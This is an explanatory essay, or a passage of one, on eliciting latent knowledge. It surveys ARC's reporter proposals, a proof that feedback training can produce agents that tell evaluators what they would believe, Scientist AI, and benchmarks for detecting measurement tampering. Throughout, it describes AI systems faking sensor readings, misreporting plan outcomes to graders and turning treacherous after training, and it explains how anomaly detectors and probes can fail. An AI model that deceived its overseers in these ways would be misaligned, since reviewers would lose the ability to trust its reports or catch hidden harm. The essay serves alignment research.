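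Some entrants wanted to train the reporter on answers from a series of increasingly careful human judges, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could learn to simulate a judge who is better than any in training but still misses some tampering. Labelling each answer with the quality of its judge would make it harder for the reporter to learn a single judge. But the reporter could then learn how the labelled data was produced, which is not a reliable guide to how a judge who produced none of it would answer.

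*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It trains a model on several levels of oversight, with the level given as an input, and aims to draw on the model's knowledge of an ideal evaluator when people use the model. ARC's worst-case objection also applies here, because an ideal evaluator supplies no training answers, but experiments are needed to find out whether a language model would fail in this way.

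### What ARC would do in practice, and what followed

Christiano and colleagues had a counterexample to each method but still thought the methods had some use. If they had to handle a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter warned of tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later is probably doing something like human simulation, so a warning that a person would not have given deserves attention even if all the other reporters disagree. Some contest entrants instead proposed selecting reporters that agreed with one another, which could favour human simulators if they were in the majority.

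This approach needs only one reporter to flag the problem, so a reviewer who consults several separately trained reporters about a plan should investigate even a single warning instead of going with the majority. The approach would stop working if developers trained reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of it. Christiano and colleagues thought it might work for mismatched concepts, but they expected it to fail for large models that do their own search or learning while making a prediction.

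In December 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture, though his co-authors had different views. The contest a few months later produced new proposals and counterexamples, but no method that ARC accepted as a solution. ARC later described the presumption of independence as central to its approach. This is the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to connect them, and ARC wanted to define it formally. It also turned to detecting anomalies in a model's computation.

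The contest results therefore do not look like the major progress that Christiano gave a 25 per cent chance. They do not settle his 50 per cent estimate, because a counterexample defeats one particular method and another might still work. To find out whether any method could work, researchers needed a precise definition of an honest answer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) set out to provide one in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

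## The weather reporter and the code checker: a 2026 proof about training on answers

ARC's builder and breaker argued about one training method at a time. Friedl and colleagues consider all methods that train an AI by giving feedback on its answers at once. A proof about all these methods needs exact definitions of a capable agent, a hidden fact and an honest answer, which they build from causal influence diagrams.

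### The weather reporter

A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net that includes an agent. Its decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, its utility nodes for the reward the agent receives, and its chance nodes for everything else. The diagram gives a probability rule for every node except the decision nodes. The agent supplies the missing rules, which make up its policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward.

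Friedl and colleagues use a weather reporter as one of their examples. A simple version, with invented numbers, has a chance node for today's air pressure, another for tomorrow's weather, a decision node for the forecast, and a utility node. An arrow from the pressure to the forecast means the reporter sees the pressure before answering. Arrows from the forecast and the weather to the utility node mean the reward depends on both. The reporter earns 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. If rain follows 80 per cent of falls in pressure, forecasting rain after a fall earns 0.8 on average, and forecasting sun earns 0.2.

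In a town where rain follows only 30 per cent of falls, forecasting sun is the better policy. Friedl and colleagues treat this town as the same diagram under a different distribution. They define an agent by the policy it would adopt under each distribution, so a description of the reporter covers its behaviour in both towns. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal under all of them.

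A variable is observable if the developers can see its value and latent if they can't. Tomorrow's weather is observable after a day's wait, so a television station can pay its reporter for correct forecasts. Whether it is raining over a stretch of ocean with no instruments is latent, so the station can't base the reporter's pay directly on it. A training strategy solves ELK if it produces a robustly capable agent that answers questions honestly, including questions about latent variables.

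Friedl and colleagues use the example of a drone to illustrate that people may have all the data a machine has and still be unable to infer what it infers. A plan that discloses every step can be opaque in the same way. Suppose a plan for moving a database lists all 600 commands, and the agent has worked out that command 212 changes a setting that makes command 540 delete the backups. The reviewer can read both commands and still not foresee the deletion.

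### Honest answers and true ones

Friedl and colleagues use two copies of the diagram. One records how the world really works and the other records how the agent believes it works. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in question. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely. In symbols, an answer y to a question about the variable Y is honest if

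P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ,

where o is what the agent observes when it answers, and P is the probability according to the agent's own model.

A statement can be honest without being true. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right about offside 99 per cent of the time. When they are wrong and he repeats their call, his call is honest but false, and nobody with the same information could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have been bribed, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest but false, this time because he is wrong about the linesmen.

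Under this definition, an honest agent has to give only its best guess. An agent that gives the diamond a 55 per cent chance of surviving a plan answers honestly if it says "the diamond will be safe", although most reviewers would want to know about the 45 per cent chance that it won't survive. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question could instead ask for the agent's probabilities, which would require a different definition of honesty. A reviewer who approves plans on one-word answers could unknowingly take large risks even if the agent is honest.

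Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions under which honest and truthful answers coincide. The first is that the agent is in a position to guess correctly, which Friedl and colleagues show is equivalent to its observations determining the answer with probability 1. The second is that the agent is capable enough, meaning that its regret stays below some threshold under every distribution in a broad set. Under the theorem, such a threshold exists, and an agent that meets both conditions always has correct best guesses.

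The proof builds on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that as an agent's regret shrinks, its model of the world must approach the true one. In the true model, the right answer has probability 1 and every other answer has probability 0. Once the agent's error on these probabilities is below one half, its model gives the right answer a probability above one half, so that answer is the agent's best guess.

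This suggests that rewarding true answers is a good way to get honest ones, even from agents that are sometimes mistaken. If an infallible video review pays the trusting referee for every correct call, he earns the most by reporting what he thinks is most likely. But Theorem 4.1 covers fewer plans than its wording may imply. Even the most capable agent will be uncertain about many of a plan's consequences, so its honest forecasts will sometimes be false.

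The result also assumes that the answer doesn't change anything else the reward depends on. Developers can meet this condition by grading an account of a plan against a fixed answer. The condition fails if the account determines whether the plan goes ahead and the reward depends on what happens next.

### The code checker

Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram to decide which answers to reward. It might be an engineer, a test program or another AI. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches what the evaluator believes and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe. It extends ARC's human simulator to evaluators of any kind.

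In the paper's example, an agent learns to say whether code is correct from examples labeled by a human engineer. Later it examines code written to contain faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent that learned to report whether code is correct will flag these faults, while one that learned to predict the engineer's label will pass the code.

Mistakes in the labels affect what training rewards. As an invented example, suppose we compare three engineers, using 1,000 pieces of code. The honest agent can always tell whether the code is correct.

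| The engineer's labels | Reward for honest answers | Reward for simulating the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 wrong, at random | 970 | 970 on average |
| 30 wrong, all on code with the same kind of timing fault | 970 | 1,000 |

Random mistakes don't reward dishonesty. The agent can't predict which 30 labels will be wrong, so its best guess for each label is still the correct answer. But it can learn that this engineer misses timing faults, and earn 30 more points by calling code with those faults correct.

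Theorem 5.1 generalizes the case of the timing faults. An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some question in training, the agent's information makes one answer most likely to be true and another most likely to be what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes such a mistake, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. This follows because training rewards answers that match the evaluator's, and a robustly capable agent gets as much reward as possible, so it gives the answer the evaluator most likely believes instead of the one most likely to be true.

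ARC had already observed that labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. The theorem adds a distinction between mistakes an agent can predict and mistakes it can't. This suggests that developers with a limited budget should put more effort into finding consistent errors than into removing every careless one.

For their theorem, Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest only if all its answers are honest, so an agent that lies only about timing faults counts as dishonest even if it answers all other questions correctly. The theorem also assumes that the agent is optimal, but real training may not teach an agent to reproduce every predictable mistake in the answers it is trained on. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments in which a strong model, trained on a weaker model's labels, avoided some of the weaker model's errors but not all.

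Correct labels remove the incentive to lie, but they don't guarantee honesty (Theorem 5.2). Suppose the evaluator never makes a mistake in training but would make one under some other distribution, and the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents. Indifferent means that, for all the developers know, the strategy could produce any of them. Then it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

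To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of telling the truth with the goal of agreeing with the evaluator. When the evaluator is always right, the same policies are optimal for both goals, so an agent that always pursues agreement gets a perfect score in training. Under the distribution where the evaluator errs, that agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend.

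### Reviewers as graders

Plan summaries fit the same diagram. The hidden variable could be whether a repair removes a fault, the agent's decision is what to write in the summary, and the evaluator is the person who grades it.

Suppose graders believe a fault is gone whenever the tests pass. They will sometimes be wrong, and an agent that understands the code can predict when. By Theorem 5.1, a robustly capable agent trained on their grades writes "the fault is gone" in those cases too. Now suppose the developers use only small repairs that the graders can check line by line, so that every grade is correct. By Theorem 5.2, the agent may still have learned to write what graders would believe rather than what is true, and the difference will appear only in repairs too large for them to check.

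Economists have designed mechanisms that reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This requires the seller to hand over the object every time, whereas the goal of ELK is an agent that stays honest when no reward depends on its answer. Developers could keep checking how approved plans turned out and reward accurate summaries. This would help with consequences that somebody eventually notices, but not with damage that stays hidden.

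### How much is impossible

According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour produces an honest agent "with certainty", which is a weaker claim than the title's "impossibility". By Theorem 5.2, training may produce a simulator, but the theorem gives no probability. A method that produced an honest agent 9,999 times out of 10,000 would still be consistent with it. The remaining case matters to someone who wants a guarantee before deploying a very powerful system. But the theorem gives no reason to think that two ways to train a coding agent are equally bad, so it doesn't help someone choose between them.

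The result also relies heavily on the condition of indifference, which the abstract leaves out. If training could produce any capable agent, and the simulator is one, then training could produce the simulator. The proof contributes the second premise by showing that the simulator is a capable agent when all the feedback is correct. Real training favours some solutions over others, but nobody has shown whether it favours honesty.

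ARC's penalties on complexity and computation were meant to create a suitable preference, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that read a model's internal computation, since they use more than the model's answers.

In other respects, the proof's assumptions make the problem easier than it is. The agent and the world share the same variables, which removes the ontology mismatch, and every question clearly refers to one of those variables. Friedl and colleagues wonder what would count as an honest answer to a question about something missing from the agent's model. They also leave out questions about causes. In their formula for the evaluator's feedback, the evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only for lack of data. They call this overly optimistic, and the people in the drone example show why.

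If a failure can occur under such favourable assumptions, it can also occur without them. Theorem 4.1's guarantee of honesty is less secure because it depends on the shared variables.

### A predictor without goals

If the trouble comes from rewarding an agent for pleasing an evaluator, one response is to build a system that nobody rewards for its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain a fixed body of data. Another answers questions with probabilities, taking into account how well each theory fits the data. The system keeps no memory between questions, and its training doesn't depend on the effects of its answers.

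One intended use of the Scientist AI is to check the actions that other AI systems propose. It estimates the chance that an action would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule. If the chance is above a threshold, the action doesn't go ahead. *AI Safety* (2026) describes this check for an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before anything runs, the predictor estimates the benefits, the harms and its own uncertainty, and partly independent controls supplement its assessment.

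Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the check more precise. Their version compares the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose the chance of harm is 1 per cent if the system does nothing and 5 per cent if it acts. Acting then raises the log-odds from about −4.60 to −2.94, an increase of about 1.65. This exceeds a threshold of 1, so with that threshold the system withholds its output and can switch to a safer fallback.

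This would give a reviewer a forecast from a system that gains nothing from approval, in place of the planner's own account. It helps only if the forecast matches what the predictor expects to happen, and ensuring that is the original problem. The 2026 paper on Scientist AI replies directly to ELK and shares an author, Francis Rhys Ward, with the impossibility paper.

The reply depends on how the training data describe what people say. If a guard writes "the diamond is safe", the data record that the guard wrote it. Whether the diamond is safe is a separate, hidden variable that may have caused the guard to write those words, though the guard's intentions might be another cause. Whenever someone makes a claim, the system has to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why they made it. Reviewers can then ask about the diamond itself instead of what a guard would say about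 it.

On paper, neither theorem applies to this design. No evaluator rewards the answers, so human mistakes enter the data as events to explain. Bengio and colleagues also require an objective with exactly one best solution, the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the data. This requirement covers every question in a fixed family, so two predictors that disagree about the diamond can't both be best.

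This requirement is hard to meet. The 2026 paper specifies what converting the data must achieve but gives no finished procedure for doing it. Computing the exact posterior is usually infeasible, so any real training run stops short of it. At that point, an honest predictor and a human simulator could be equally far from the best solution, and which one results would again depend on what training happens to favour.

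Even a unique answer is useful only if the question keeps its intended meaning. The variable named "the diamond is safe" could come to stand for "an observer would conclude that the diamond is safe". Bengio and colleagues expect the variable to keep its intended meaning because the same words appear in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and reports of measurements, and a variable with a different meaning would fit this evidence less well or take longer to describe. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by comparing the answers to differently worded versions of a question.

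The assumption may not hold in the vault. Most of the data are things people said, and a variable that tracks what observers conclude would explain those very well. Measurements that contradict people would distinguish the two meanings, but a plan that fools both the people and the instruments produces no such contradiction. ARC's Game of Life example is another reason for doubt, because the intended meaning takes longer to describe there.

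Scientist AI deals better with hidden goals than with human simulation. The 2025 paper points out that a theory with a hidden agenda needs a longer description, and that every 10 extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable at the outset. This is a reason to expect few such theories, but it doesn't apply to a human simulator, which has no agenda.

The safety theorem in the 2026 paper has a similar limit. It says that

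chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are small without measuring them. They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated errors. One mistaken forecast about one plan is enough to lose a diamond or a database.

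They also exclude harms that the posterior doesn't predict, and they acknowledge that ELK "is not fully resolved", because a network could hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. Although Scientist AI shows that the theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of training, it doesn't yet give reviewers a forecast they can rely on.

### Training on a description of the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps the evaluator and accepts that a model may learn to simulate it. The method tells the model during training who is judging each answer. If people later describe a judge who knows the truth, and the model gives the answer this judge would approve, then the model tells the truth by simulating the judge.

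One experiment tested this with political bias. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on responses written from four political perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, each labeled with its perspective. They then gave the model a label it had not seen in training, "UNBIASED", and tested it on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides of an issue. Another language model judged whether Llama had treated the two sides alike.

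It did so in 64.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 49.8 per cent after training on the same data without labels and 49.4 per cent with randomly shuffled labels, so the content of the labels mattered. The original model, which had not been trained on the biased data, scored 82.0 per cent when given the same instruction to be unbiased. The labels therefore recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the biased training. The model that judged the answers was closely related to the one that wrote the training data, so the researchers treat the results as directional.

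Political bias is an easy case for the method because the training judges erred in opposite directions, and an unbiased judge lies somewhere between them. Reviewers who can't see a hidden consequence, however, all err towards approval.

The other experiment comes closer to ELK, because the model had to contradict a user about a fact. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, was given an addition problem with two one-digit numbers and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s was the evaluator's "suggestibility". In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label gave the model its value. In the main test, the label gave a value of zero, well below the training range.

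Models trained without labels wrongly agreed with users 47.9 per cent of the time. With labels, the rate fell to 21.6 per cent, and accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. These figures are averages, and results varied between training runs. The researchers repeated the training nine times from different random starting points. In six runs the model learned to follow the label closely, but in the other three it kept agreeing with users, as the original model had.

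The reward rule explains part of the success. Averaged over training, s is 1, so without a label a model earns as much reward for agreeing with a wrong answer as for correcting it. This is close to the tie in Theorem 5.2, and the unlabelled models' rate of wrong agreement stayed about where it had started, at 47.4 per cent. With the label, a model can tell when s is below 1, which is half of the time, and correcting the user then earns more reward. The model could therefore learn from rewarded examples to correct the user when the number is low, and a suggestibility of zero only extends that pattern.

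Reviewers of difficult plans have no such examples. A developer might train on summaries labelled "graded by a junior engineer" and "graded by a senior engineer", then ask for a summary to be "graded by someone who knows everything this plan will cause". Nobody could have rewarded a summary under that last label during training. The model might take the label literally and report the deleted backups, or it might treat it as another phrase the same engineers use and write what the most careful of them would believe. Both kinds of model do equally well in training, so Theorem 5.2 still applies unless training favours one of them.

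*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses the risk that a model discounts a label it finds implausible. The researchers expect models to take such labels seriously to some extent, because a description of the judge is useful information, but are uncertain. In a harder experiment, the experimenters would plant a fault that every judge in training misses, whatever the judge's label.

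## Measurement tampering benchmarks: a good result with the wrong cause

The impossibility proof doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal computation, and ARC proposed one in November 2022. To reject a plan that fakes the camera feed, the vault's owners only need to know whether the predicted picture of a diamond comes about in the usual way, so the method doesn't have to translate everything the predictor represents the way a reporter would.

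The Alignment Research Center calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. It looks for inputs that a model handles in an unusual way, while ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A plan may keep the diamond on camera for a new reason even if it looks routine, or for a familiar reason even if its steps are very odd.

### The usual reason for a picture of a diamond

The owners first collect trusted cases, in which the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera and they are sure the diamond is really there. They then look for an explanation of these forecasts in the predictor's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The forecasts follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras agree on where it is, and it looks like the same diamond from one frame to the next. If the predictor works like a simulation of physics, the explanation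 might be that light keeps reflecting off atoms whose arrangement stays the same.

When the planner proposes something new and the predictor again forecasts a diamond, the owners check whether that explanation accounts for the new forecast. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays steady, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. In ARC's view, even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check. Atoms normally stay in place because they withstand small disturbances, whereas here a large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement.

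A real predictor may forecast a diamond for many separate reasons, and the owners may not know which of them are harmless. ARC's procedure starts from a limit, ε (epsilon), on the share of trusted forecasts that could be due to tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted forecasts could be the complete set of harmless ones. The owners accept a new plan only if every such set explains the forecast for that plan.

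In an invented example, there are 1,000 trusted forecasts and a limit of 2 per cent. In 600 of them no robber comes, in 390 a locked door stops the robber, and in 10 the diamond appears through an unidentified mechanism. The absence of a robber and the locked door together explain 99 per cent of the forecasts, so the unidentified mechanism could be tampering, and the owners reject a new plan that relies on it. They also reject a plan that relies on a mechanism that occurs in none of the 1,000 forecasts. They accept a plan that relies on the locked door, because no set of reasons without the door explains 98 per cent of the forecasts.

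Rare but harmless reasons cause false alarms. If 100 reasons each accounted for 1 per cent of the forecasts, the owners could leave out any one of them and still explain 99 per cent, so they would have to reject every plan. ARC considers these false alarms manageable because more carefully prepared trusted cases would justify a lower limit on the share left unexplained.

The procedure depends on a definition of "explanation" that ARC did not have. ARC did not expect to prove mathematically how a complicated predictor's weights lead to its forecasts, so it looked for a weaker kind of argument, based on the presumption of independence. Even with a definition, someone would have to find the explanation for a particular network, and ARC thought there was a good chance this would be impossible.

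The same check might reveal a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well during training but stops once it can get away with behaving badly. Filan (2023) presents this as the hope behind the research in his introduction to an interview with the ARC researcher Mark Xu. The AI's good behaviour in training and its bad behaviour later could involve the same parts of the network, but ARC hopes the two would have different explanations.

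ARC also recommended experiments, because existing models already pose hard problems of anomaly detection, though not hard cases of ELK. One suggested test uses a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model so that only certain inputs trigger it. The experimenters know the triggering inputs, so they can easily check whether a detector works.

### Harmless plans that work in a new way

A good new plan can also succeed for an unusual reason. Suppose the trusted cases all come from nights when nobody tried to steal the diamond. The first time the vault traps a robber, the diamond stays on camera for a reason that is absent from the trusted cases. A sensitive detector may flag this new defence, which the SmartVault's owners want, just as it would flag a photograph taped to the lens. Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post, thought that wanting to do things for unusual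 reasons was the typical important case.

ARC agrees that this is a severe problem, but thinks an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still do superhuman work. A plan may be too complicated for anyone to follow but still keep the diamond on camera in the usual way, by keeping it in the room. In other uses, such as watching for a treacherous turn, it may be enough to stop the system and have people examine the flagged case. This doesn't help when people can't judge a plan even after examining it.

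ARC's main reply is that several sensors together can pick out the event the owners care about. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of a camera. On a quiet night, the diamond's presence causes both the picture and the plate's reading. It also causes both when the vault traps a robber. When a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings look right even without the diamond. The owners can therefore investigate why the sensors agree by looking for the common cause of their readings.

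For a new plan, the owners look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately, but for as little as possible of the agreement between them. If the plan uses the trap, any explanation of the readings has to include how the trap keeps the diamond safe. That step also accounts for the agreement, because the trusted cases already connect the diamond's safety with both sensors. If the plan tampers with the sensors, an explanation can account for the picture and the weight separately and leave their agreement unexplained, so the owners flag the plan. In 2022 ARC thought this could work for simple kinds of explanation, but it had mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

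### The vault as a dataset

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiments based on these ideas. In measurement tampering, an AI system makes several measurements show a good result without achieving it. The paper introduces four datasets for testing ways to detect this. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a label for whether the desired outcome actually happened.

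| Dataset | Text | Measurements | Real success | Fake success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a list that holds a "Diamond" object | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | The object is still in the list | The object is gone, but all three measurements look right |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to earn a set profit by a deadline | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | The money is in the account | The money is missing, but all three checks find it |
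| Text properties | A passage and a list of conditions, each of which triggers changes to the passage | Whether the changed passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | The passage meets the last condition | Other conditions triggered similar changes |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, a function and 5 to 10 test cases | Whether the function passes each test | The function is correct | The function passes every test but is wrong |

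Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and a wider untrusted part that includes the fake successes. Detector developers get the texts and the measurements, and know which part each example comes from. They don't get the true labels for the untrusted part, because in practice it would consist of cases that nobody understands. Roger and colleagues used those labels to score the detectors and to train a comparison model that served as a ceiling. They also used them to choose which detectors to present in the main part of the paper, so the published selection may look somewhat better than a developer without true labels could expect.

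In one fake success from the vault data, the protector's code changes the vault so that it always reports a shine of 5 and prints "Diamond". The robber's code then removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. A program assembled thousands of such actions from 29 easy templates, which never lead to successful tampering, and 76 hard ones. The training data contained 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent were fake successes and 40 per cent were real successes.

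The generated stories are closer to plan review. In one of them, an AI with two months to earn 5 billion dollars copies the bank's website, sends the auditor a fraudulent email with the new address, and prepares voices for customers who don't exist. A detector can't succeed just by looking for crime, because in other stories the AI uses hacking or forgery to make real money, or outsiders try to make a successful AI look like a failure. Nobody carries out the plans, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there.

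GPT-4 supplied the true labels when asked directly, but Roger and colleagues expect direct questions to fail in the cases that matter, which is why a detector is still needed. A model trained on human writing has seen no correct answers to questions that require superhuman understanding, so it would probably answer with what people believe. They therefore trained smaller models to predict the measurements, like the SmartVault's predictor.

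### Why tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden facts

Tampering can fail, and a failed attempt may leave evidence. If a system hacks only one of two cameras, the videos contradict each other, whereas both show an empty pedestal when an honest plan to protect the diamond fails. Roger and colleagues hope that when a plan involves tampering, the predictor's computation will include the possibility that evidence of it turns up, even if the predicted outcome is successful tampering.

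They also expect measurements to agree for different reasons in real and fake successes, as in ARC's example with the camera and the pressure plate. This requires several measurements, or one detailed enough to have parts that could conflict, such as a video. It also requires the predictor to infer whether the diamond is there and use the result to predict every measurement. If it computed each measurement separately, there would be no shared step for a detector to find.

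Most hidden facts don't have this structure. A planner may know that a medicine will cause a side effect in ten years, but it doesn't have to make any sensor readings agree to hide that. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up by the same researchers, compares the problem with the general one of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. They think tampering detection is more likely to work, although a general solution would be more valuable.

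Roger and colleagues call their view speculative. Some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail. Evidence of tampering may also come from someone other than the AI, so a detector that looks for it could flag a plan in which the AI protects the sensors from an outside attack. Even a perfect tampering detector would cover only concrete results that people can measure soon after an action. It could establish whether a power plant run by an AI really generates electricity, but it might not help much in judging whether an AI's research is any good.

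### How the detectors work

Roger and colleagues trained language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements from the text. Most of their detectors use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a model's activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input.

One detector is a probe trained to look for evidence of tampering. It learns to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other, since a contradiction suggests that someone tampered and partly failed. Roger and colleagues then apply it to examples where all the measurements are positive, hoping that it has learned to recognise tampering in general.

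A method called dirtiness probing trains a probe to distinguish trusted successes from apparent successes in the untrusted data. The untrusted examples include both real and fake successes, but the fake ones may look less like the trusted successes and so get higher scores. Another method, probing after concept erasure, first removes from the activations the direction that indicates whether all the measurements are positive. A probe trained on the trusted examples then has to rely on something else, which could be whether the outcome really happened.

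Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. It still uses all the data to train the model to predict individual measurements, but it leaves out the untrusted examples where every measurement is positive when training the model to predict whether they all are. This is meant to make the overall prediction depend on whether the diamond is there, rather than on clues that the tampering will succeed.

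The simple baselines are a model trained on the trusted data alone and the measurement predictor, which might be more confident about real successes than fake ones. Roger and colleagues compare all the detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a random real success as more genuine than a random fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### What the scores show

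On the vault data, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the methods come to the ceiling, which is the score of a probe trained on the true labels. They write in their results that none comes close, but in their discussion that the best ones almost match it.

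The detectors did about as well on kinds of action that had been left out of training, which is encouraging for catching new tricks. But when Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords, symbols and other common words with random letters, the scores hardly changed. They take this as a hint that the models mostly found patterns in the data that have little to do with knowing Python. A high score on the vault data is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the predictor's knowledge of where the diamond is.

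Exclusion fine-tuning has a similar weakness. A version that kept only the training on overall success scored 0.90, slightly higher than the full method, so the theory behind the method probably doesn't explain why it worked.

Detection was harder on the story data. The three probing methods clearly beat the baselines, but none came close to a probe trained on the true labels, which was nearly perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On an easier set of stories, dirtiness probing and the probe for evidence of tampering both succeeded completely, as far as Roger and colleagues could measure.

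In another variation, each story stated whether the auditor would find contradictions or evidence of tampering. This caused the probe for evidence of tampering to fail. Roger and colleagues suggest that it learned to recognise whether the overseer would find evidence, rather than whether there was any tampering. This is the human simulator's mistake, made here by a detector that reads activations. Some versions that trained a whole model without first teaching it to predict measurements scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

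On the text properties dataset, the detectors improved modestly on the baselines. On function correctness, the dataset most like reviewing a coding agent's work, no detector beat the simplest baselines. The models predicted even the test results poorly, so they may have had little knowledge for a detector to find. Both datasets also lack clear traces of failed tampering. In function correctness, for example, a programming error can make a function pass some tests and fail others without any tampering. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the poor scores came from a weakness in their detectors or an unrealistic feature of the data.

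### Work on anomaly detection since 2023

Later researchers have tried other ways to recognise an unusual mechanism. EleutherAI, an AI research group, studied models trained to give unreliable answers in certain contexts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors distinguished such answers well on some tasks. These tasks differ from those in the four datasets, so the results don't show whether anyone could now do better on function correctness.

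*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing mechanisms without first finding the kind of explanation ARC wants. It uses influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example slightly more or less weight would change a model's behaviour on another example. If the model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same parameters in the same way, the method treats the mechanisms as similar. A defender who receives a finished model and knows nothing about its training can compare a new input with a set of trusted examples. The objection about novel plans still applies, because the model's behaviour on a new defence may also depend on parameters that the trusted examples don't use.

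The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has kept working on the theoretical problem. It describes its current research as working out how to produce formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. Its 2022 plan needed such explanations before anyone could use it to check the SmartVault.

### What a detector would do for the vault's owners

The detectors in these experiments work from the text of a plan or program, without anyone carrying it out, so a reviewer could use one before approving a plan. Suppose the SmartVault's owners have a detector that catches 90 per cent of faked plans and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. In the earlier example, 100 plans protected the diamond and 20 faked the camera feed. The detector would let through 95 sound plans and 2 fakes, so about 2 per cent of approvals would be bad. Now suppose a stronger planner finds 2,000 ways to fake the feed.

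| Sound plans | Faked plans | Sound plans approved | Faked plans approved | Bad approvals without the detector | Bad approvals with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 95 | 2 | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 95 | 200 | 95% | 68% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. It lets through 95 per cent of sound plans and 10 per cent of fakes, so it makes the ratio of fakes to sound plans 9.5 times smaller, whatever that ratio was. With 20 fakes, most approved plans are therefore sound. With 2,000, the owners would need a detector that caught 99.9 per cent of fakes to bring the share of approved plans that are fake back to 2 per cent.

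An AUROC doesn't include this ratio either, because it compares one real success with one fake at a time. It also doesn't determine where to set the cutoff for flagging a plan. Roger and colleagues chose a cutoff for the vault data by modelling the scores as two overlapping bell curves, aiming to let through 5 per cent of fakes. The probe for evidence of tampering let through 3.8 per cent. If its two curves were equally wide, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 would also reject more than a third of the sound plans at that cutoff. On the same assumption, the invented detector would have an AUROC of about 0.98, which is better than any they report for the vault.

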